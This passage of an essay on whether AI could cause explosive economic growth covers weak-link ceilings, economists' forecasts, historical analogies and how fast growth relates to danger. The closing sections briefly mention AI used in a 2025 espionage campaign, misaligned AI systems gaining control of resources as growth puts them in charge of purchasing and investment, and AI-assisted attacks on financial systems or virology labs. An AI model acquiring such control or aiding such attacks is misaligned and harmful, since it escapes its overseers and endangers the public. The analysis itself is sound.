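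The tenfold ceiling depends on people staying in the jobs they had. If everyone whose tasks AI had taken over moved to the remaining tenth of tasks, ten times as much human work would go into them, raising *H* to 10 and the ceiling to 100. Erdil and Besiroglu assume such a shift, which is why they get a hundredfold increase from the same 90 per cent automation. Some people would retrain and others couldn't or wouldn't, so the ceiling would be somewhere between tenfold and a hundredfold.

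The ceiling also depends on how hard it is to replace one kind of work with another. The formula above corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If people stay in their current work, an elasticity of 0.3 lowers the ceiling from 10 to 2.7, and one of 0.75 raises it to 1,000. The estimates that economists cite for capital and labour run from about 0.4 to 0.87, but all come from economies in which machines could not do most human work, so the size of the ceiling is close to unknown.

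Even a low ceiling allows a period of remarkable growth. If output rose tenfold over 20 years, it would grow by an average of 12 per cent a year. China has sustained about 10 per cent a year, but no rich country has done so for two decades. After those 20 years, growth would fall back to the pace at which people improved at the tasks left to them.

The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks, slowly at first and then very fast. With unlimited AI work and *H* still at 1, reducing the human share from 10 to 9 per cent raises output by 11 per cent, while reducing it from 2 to 1 per cent doubles output. Most of the growth would come at the end, when AI took over the last few kinds of work.

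So a great deal depends on whether there will always be a last few tasks that need people. Korinek and Suh (2024) imagine all work broken into small tasks of varying complexity, with AI gradually becoming able to do harder ones. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can get, and enough of them are very complex, people always have work and wages may rise forever. Otherwise human work can run out. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, suggest some jobs that people may keep for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Machines may never take over professional sport, since the audience wants to watch people. But if only jobs like that remain, they may not hold back growth much in the rest of the economy.

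### What economists expect

In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek show that standard models allow almost any outcome, from lower growth to infinite output in finite time. Economists' numerical estimates differ almost as widely.

Jones and Tonetti make the most detailed case for a slow acceleration. They first estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, so the economy gained whenever a task moved from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87 per cent of their later productivity growth.

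They then project this forward, assuming that automation speeds up research as well as production. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some tasks always need people.

A separate calculation shows how much weak links limit the gains from AI in their model. Unlimited, free AI work on a third of the economy, roughly everything people now do at a computer, would raise output by only 18 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of their 0.3, the gain would be 50 per cent.

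These projections are less certain than their basis in historical data suggests. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT when machines took over each task on a long list. If the true pace was half ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum advantage of machines over people in American business as a whole falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. They describe the paper as preliminary. The historical projection also assumes that AI will spread through the economy's tasks as earlier machines did, which is the point in dispute.

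| Source | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024), as Jones and Tonetti report | Less than 0.1 points added to yearly productivity growth over the next decade |
| Aghion and Bunel (2024), as Jones and Tonetti report | 0.7 points added over the next decade |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Growth of 2.5 per cent a year by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | Nearly 10 per cent by 2040, explosive before 2060 |
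| Davidson, as Erdil and Besiroglu report | 30 per cent chance of explosive growth this century, given advanced enough AI |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | About even odds of explosive growth this century |

Some people outside economics expect much faster growth. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones, predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint.

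In both Jones and Tonetti's model and Erdil and Besiroglu's, growth explodes if AI can do every task, and stays limited if a fixed share of tasks always needs people. The two camps disagree about how soon AI will be able to do the last tasks and how much those tasks hold back the rest. Current evidence supports the economists' forecasts for the next few years, since AI is still weak or untested in much physical work and firms adopt it slowly, but it is little help in forecasting growth in 2050.

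### Whether growth has sped up yet

Output statistics so far show no new era of growth. American income per person has grown by an average of about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, still describes that rate as stable.

National statistics would reveal a large acceleration quickly and a small one hardly at all. Growth in a single year typically differs from the average by about 2 percentage points. For an increase of *d* points to stand out clearly from this noise, we need roughly

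years of data = (4 ÷ *d*)²

A rise in growth from 2 to 4 per cent would be clear in about four years, but a rise from 2 to 2.2 per cent would take 400 years to detect. We can therefore rule out that explosive growth has begun, but not that AI has started to add a few tenths of a percentage point.

Statisticians may also miss some of the benefit, because people pay nothing for many digital services, but the amount they miss is probably small. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points to yearly American growth between 1995 and 2014.

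### Steam, electricity and nuclear weapons

Steam power, electricity and computers are *general-purpose technologies*, whose effects spread through the whole economy. Jones finds no sign that electricity, the combustion engine or the computer changed America's long-run growth rate. Perhaps the economy needed each of them just to keep growing at 2 per cent. On that view, AI would be the next in the series and would make up for the fading contribution of earlier inventions.

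The Industrial Revolution is the exception, because growth in output per person rose from near zero to about 2 per cent a year. Steam contributed to that change, but slowly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added very little to British productivity before 1830, more than sixty years after James Watt developed his improved engine. A new era of growth can therefore begin long before it shows in the figures, and no single machine has to cause it.

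Steam-era Britain also tried to keep its advantage by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually dropped the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as a reason to doubt that governments could hold back AI for decades if it promised very fast growth. The precedent is weak evidence at most, because modern governments have far better means of control and advanced chips come from only a few factories.

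Electricity is the better comparison for AI as it is now. Electric motors replaced muscle and left everything else to people, just as current AI replaces some mental work and leaves the rest. The comparison would stop holding only if AI could do nearly all the remaining work, because the slow growth of the human workforce would then no longer limit total output.

Nuclear weapons were a much larger jump in one dangerous ability than any of these, but they are a poor model for growth because a bomb does no useful work and can't help to build the next one. They are a more useful comparison for danger, since they show that a technology can transform what states are able to destroy while the economy carries on as before. Governments have also partly limited the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium. Chips are the nearest equivalent for AI, but developers keep finding ways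 to reach a given ability with less computing, whereas a bomb always needs a minimum amount of fissile material.

### Tool or agent

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI breaks with earlier technology because it is an agent rather than a tool. An AI can make its own decisions, whereas a printing press can't choose which books to print and an atomic bomb can't choose which city to destroy.

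A tool makes its user more productive, so total output still depends on the number of users, whereas an agent adds to the number of workers. Jones observes that computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. As long as people have to make those decisions, human attention limits what extra computers can add. Agents remove that limit to the extent that they can choose the next step well without help.

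That is a matter of degree, because systems differ in how often a person has to decide something. An autopilot flies an aircraft for hours, and trading programs buy and sell shares faster than anyone could approve the trades. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, AI did most of the tactical work but people still chose the targets. An agent also doesn't need aims of its own, since it can pursue exactly the task its user gave it.

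Most of what distinguishes AI from earlier technology is an extension of something older:

| Feature | Earlier examples | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap copying | Books, recordings, software | Larger: the copy can do skilled work |
| Taking over human tasks | Looms, tractors, lifts without operators | Larger: one technology covers many kinds of work |
| Acting without constant instruction | Autopilots, trading programs | Larger: longer and more varied tasks |
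| Speeding up its own improvement | Computers that help design chips | Larger so far; new if people are no longer needed |
| Labour that investment can multiply | Horses and oxen, for muscle power | New, if it covers nearly all human work |

Labour that investors can multiply at will, and that can do nearly everything people do, would have no precedent. Farmers could breed as many horses as they could feed, but a horse couldn't run a farm or invent a better plough. Such labour doesn't exist yet, so the case that AI differs in kind from earlier technology depends on someone developing it. That would take much more than the ability to copy a model, which developers have had for years.

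### Growth and danger

Fast growth would give people less time to respond. Suppose a safety law takes five years from first proposal to enforcement. With annual growth of 3 per cent, the economy would be 16 per cent larger by the time the law took effect, but with 30 per cent it would be 3.7 times as large, and the law might deal with firms and machines that no longer matter. AI could help to draft and enforce laws, but elections, court cases and treaties depend on people reaching agreement.

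Total growth might give little warning of a new growth mode, which Hanson points out can exist on a small scale well before it affects the whole economy. Suppose firms run almost entirely by AI make up 1 per cent of output and grow by 30 per cent a year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. In the first year they raise total growth from 3 to just under 3.3 per cent, which nobody would notice. After 20 years they make up about half the economy. Governments that want early warning would do better to track the output and growth of such firms than to wait for national figures.

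Growth would also put more resources under AI direction. Owners of AI-run firms would have reason to let the AI make purchases, hire people and choose investments, since waiting for human approval would slow them down. Misaligned systems would then already control much of what they would need to acquire in Karnofsky's argument. If the systems were obedient, the few people who gave them orders would have that power instead. Larger output could also fund better defences and safety research, so growth alone doesn't determine which side gains.

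In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people remain essential to some weak-link tasks, nearly all income eventually goes to labour, because machines become abundant while human work stays scarce. People could then refuse to do those tasks, which would be a strong check on anyone who controlled the machines. If AI can do everything, all income goes to the owners of capital and the check disappears. AI would have to be able to do every task both for growth to become explosive and for an AI workforce to stop depending on people.

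Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones & Chris Tonetti on Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) notes that a slow acceleration would give people more time to prepare for that. But Jones warns that weak links may bring some dangers forward even as they delay the benefits. In the formula for output, with *X* at 1, making the scarce tenth of work 100 times more plentiful raises output by 11 per cent, while cutting it to a hundredth of its original level lowers output by 91 per cent. An attacker needs to break only one essential link, and Jones gives the examples of an AI-assisted attack on the financial system or on a virology laboratory. An AI that was superhuman at software and mediocre at everything else might be enough for such an attack long before it visibly affected growth.
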